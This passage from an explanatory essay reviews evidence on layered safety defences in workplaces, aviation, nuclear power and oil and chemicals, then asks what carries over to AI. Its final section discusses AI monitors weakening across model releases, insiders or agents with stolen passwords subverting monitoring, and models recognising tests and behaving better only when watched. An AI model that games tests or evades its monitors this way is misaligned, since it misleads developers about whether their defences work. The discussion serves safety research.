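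Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, estimate that certification to a safety management standard cut injury and illness cases at American workplaces by 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24%. Certification was not randomly assigned, so the researchers matched certified sites with similar uncertified ones and compared how their injury rates changed.

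Suppose certified sites go from 5 cases per 100 workers to 3.2, while similar uncertified sites go from 5 to 4. Judging by the uncertified sites, the certified sites would probably have fallen to 4 without certification, so the estimated effect of certification is the further drop from 4 to 3.2, or 20%.

The sites that sought certification were safer to begin with. The method controls for lasting differences like that, but it doesn't control for changes over time, as in the study of American banks. For example, a new manager who cares about safety might apply for the certificate and repair the machines in the same year, and the method would then attribute the effect of the repairs to certification.

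Danish data give a reason to take that possibility seriously. *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) compared 805 workplaces that obtained a certificate with 12,297 that didn't. The certified workplaces had 14% fewer severe accidents two years before certification and 15% fewer three years after it. A further 20% improvement would have widened the gap to about 31%, outside the study's margin of error.

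The two results may be compatible. The Danish study looked at reportable accidents, especially severe ones, while the American figure covers all recorded injuries and illnesses. Danish workplaces may also have improved while preparing for certification, more than two years before they received it, in which case the standard helped but measuring from the certification date would not show it. Or the certified workplaces may simply have been careful already. Which explanation is right matters to a company deciding whether to adopt the standard, but not to a customer choosing a safe supplier.

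Two smaller pieces of evidence don't settle the matter. Ghahramani and Summala (2015), in *A study of the effect of OHSAS 18001*, compared three certified and three uncertified companies in Iran and found no overall effect on injuries. One certified company's average injury rate fell from about 16 per 100 employees a year to 5, but its rate had already been falling for several years before certification.

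Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 Certification and Operating Performance*, studied 211 certified American manufacturers. Safety improved after certification, and it improved more at companies whose operations were complex and tightly coupled, the two properties that Perrow thought made accidents inevitable. If that is right, formal management helps most where it is hardest to do. But the study measured both properties crudely, inferring complexity from how much a company relied on research and on labour, and coupling from its inventories. These measures are weak evidence of whether one failure in a plant can set off another.

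### Aviation

Between 1968 and 1977, about one airline passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide. Between 2018 and 2022, it was about one for every 13.7 million, as Arnold Barnett of MIT and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024. The risk fell by a factor of 39, even though the later period includes both 737 MAX crashes.

Airlines probably have the most impressive safety record of any hazardous industry, and people often cite it in favour of layered defence. But the record can't show which layer reduced the risk most, because over those fifty years airlines got more reliable engines, better navigation, flight simulators and several new warning systems, and investigators published what they learned from each crash. Formal safety management is also unlikely to explain most of the improvement, since the risk had already fallen almost eightfold by 1998–2007 and international rules only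 began to require airlines to have such systems towards the end of that decade. The risk has fallen about fivefold since, and those systems may have helped.

There are more specific estimates for collision warnings. If two aircraft get too close, an onboard system tells the pilots to climb or descend. It is a separate layer behind the air traffic controller. The international design standard, which engineers check by simulating many near-collisions, sets the share of collisions that may remain:

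| The other aircraft | Collisions that may remain |
|---|---|
| Has no such system | 18% |
| Has the system, and its pilots follow it | 4% |
| Has the system, and its pilots ignore it | 32% |

An aircraft that ignores its collision-warning system is more dangerous than one without the system, because the systems on two approaching aircraft coordinate which one climbs and which descends. In 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, a controller told a Russian airliner to descend while its warning system told it to climb. The crew obeyed the controller. The crew of the other aircraft, a cargo plane, followed their own system's instruction to descend, and the two aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board. Either layer alone might have prevented the collision. The percentages are also simulated, and real collisions are too rare to provide a reliable figure.

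Evidence that terrain warnings prevent crashes is mostly a before-and-after trend. By one commonly cited count, fatal crashes in which pilots flew a working large passenger aircraft into the ground fell from about 3.5 a year to about 2 in the mid-1970s, when the first warning systems were coming into use. The numbers are small, and controllers were getting their own low-altitude alerts at around the same time, so it is unclear how much of the drop the cockpit warnings caused. The early systems measured the height directly below the aircraft, so they gave little notice of a steep mountain ahead. In 1995, the warning on an American Airlines flight near Cali, Colombia, worked as designed but sounded only about 12 seconds before a crash that killed 159 people. Later versions compare the aircraft's position with a map of the terrain, so they can warn pilots much earlier.

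### Nuclear power

Serious reactor accidents are too rare to be a useful measure of safety, so the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission counts close calls. It calls an event a precursor if, given what had already gone wrong, the chance of damage to the reactor core was at least one in a million, and a "significant" precursor if the chance was at least one in 1,000. One significant precursor was discovered in 2002 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where acid had eaten a deep cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel. The regulator found no others in the following two decades.

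In August 2020, a single windstorm removed a nuclear plant's first layer of defence and threatened its second. The storm cut the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa off from the electricity grid. The backup generators started, but debris from the storm began to clog the water system that cooled them. The regulator put the chance of core damage at about 8 in 10,000.

The regulator also keeps a database of common-cause failures. Estimates based on it usually find that a few percent of equipment failures share a cause with failures of similar equipment. As with the email agent's three layers, even a small share can account for most cases in which every backup fails.

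These records are useful because they come from decades of operation at many similar plants. Their main weakness is that analysts calculate a one-in-10,000 chance of core damage from a model of the plant rather than observing it. If the model leaves out a way for several backups to fail together, the result will be too low.

At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, flooding was the shared cause of the failures. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut the plant's outside power, and the backup diesel generators started as intended. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded the plant, which was designed for a much lower one. The water disabled most of the generators, along with electrical panels and the batteries for some of the reactors, and three reactors melted down.

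Having different types of generator helped at Units 5 and 6. Most of the generators needed seawater for cooling, but a few were air-cooled, and one of these kept running at Unit 6. Operators used its power to cool both units, and neither melted down. Two other air-cooled generators also stayed dry, but they could not supply power because the flood destroyed the panels that connected them to the reactors. In a gap analysis that listed only generators, those two would have counted as independent layers.

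A commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the Fukushima nuclear accident "profoundly manmade" because the operator and the regulators had known that a tsunami could be larger than the plant was designed for. Weak management had left all of the equipment exposed to the same flood, which disabled it.

### Oil, gas and chemicals

In March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a 170-foot tower with flammable liquid. The liquid overflowed into an old vent system that released it into the open air instead of burning it off safely, and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180.

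The tower had instruments to prevent this. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the level gauge was wrongly calibrated, so it showed a low and falling level while the tower was nearly full. A separate high-level alarm never sounded. The glass for checking the level by eye was too dirty to use. The tower nominally had several layers of defence, but poor maintenance had disabled most of them.

The board also found that BP had been reassured by the refinery's low rate of personal injuries. That rate mostly reflects falls, cuts and similar accidents, which have little to do with whether a tower will explode. This limits the evidence for OHSAS 18001, because a 20% fall in ordinary injuries doesn't show that a company has become any less likely to have a disaster.

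Eleven people died when BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out under the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in April 2010. BP's investigation identified eight barriers that failed. The cement at the bottom of the well didn't hold back the gas. The crew accepted a pressure test result that should have worried them, then failed to notice for some time that oil and gas were flowing into the well. The last barrier, a stack of valves and blades on the seabed called the blowout preventer, didn't seal the well. The Chemical Safety Board later found that the preventer's supposedly redundant controls already had two wiring faults and two failed batteries before the accident, which nobody had noticed.

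Investigators look at barriers only after a failure, so they can't show how many other blowouts the same kinds of barrier had stopped. Norway's offshore regulator has collected better data since the early 2000s, from routine tests of gas detectors, shutdown valves and other safety equipment. Failure rates are typically around 1% or 2% but vary widely between installations. A company can compare these rates with the ones in its risk calculations. But the operators test each barrier separately, so the data don't show how often several would fail in the same emergency.

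### What may not carry over to AI

Barnett and Reig Torra could measure a tiny risk because passengers board aircraft billions of times a year and somebody nearly always notices a crash. AI has no comparable record of catastrophes, and the public record of smaller incidents comes mostly from news reports. But an AI company is better placed than a hospital to test defences against frequent, minor failures. It could copy the Norwegian checklist trial by giving a second monitoring system to one product team after another in random order, and count unwanted purchases or leaked data before and after. Each team might provide more cases in a week than a surgical department does in a year. The company wouldn't learn much from the results about theft of the model or loss of control, for the same reason that BP learned little about explosions from injury rates.

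Evidence about AI also goes out of date faster. The Norwegian trial lasted ten months, and surgery changed little in that time. At the recent pace, an AI company would release nearly three major models in ten months, and about ten during a follow-up as long as the Danish one. A monitor that caught 90% of the first model's dangerous actions might catch far fewer of the third's. Findings about people should last longer. A reviewer who relaxes because a colleague is also checking will probably do so whichever model wrote the code.

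Most of the failures in these industries were accidents, so failure rates from hospitals or oil platforms are a poor guide to misuse by attackers, who can look for the weakest reviewer. A defence against one attacker can also help another. After September 11, 2001, airlines fitted cockpit doors that hijackers couldn't break down. In 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot used such a door to lock the captain out and deliberately crashed the aircraft, killing all 150 people aboard. An AI company that protects its monitoring system by letting only a few engineers change it should ask what happens if one of them is the attacker, or if an agent obtains one of their passwords.

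The last difference is that an AI model may detect signs that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would, whereas a shutdown valve works the same way whether or not an inspector is watching. People also change their behaviour when they are observed (the Hawthorne effect), which complicates the checklist studies. Machines can be programmed to do so too. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Researchers had noticed the discrepancy by measuring the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads.

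Volkswagen's engineers wrote their test-detecting software on purpose, but a model could learn to recognise tests without anybody intending it, and the AI developer's own engineers might not know. This could also mislead the developer about several layers of defence at once. If the agent behaves well in every staged attack, its training will look effective, and its monitor and reviewer will have little or no bad behaviour to catch. The nearest equivalent of measuring exhaust on the road is to read transcripts of real use and to hide test cases among real work. The hidden tests will work only while the model can't tell them from real work.
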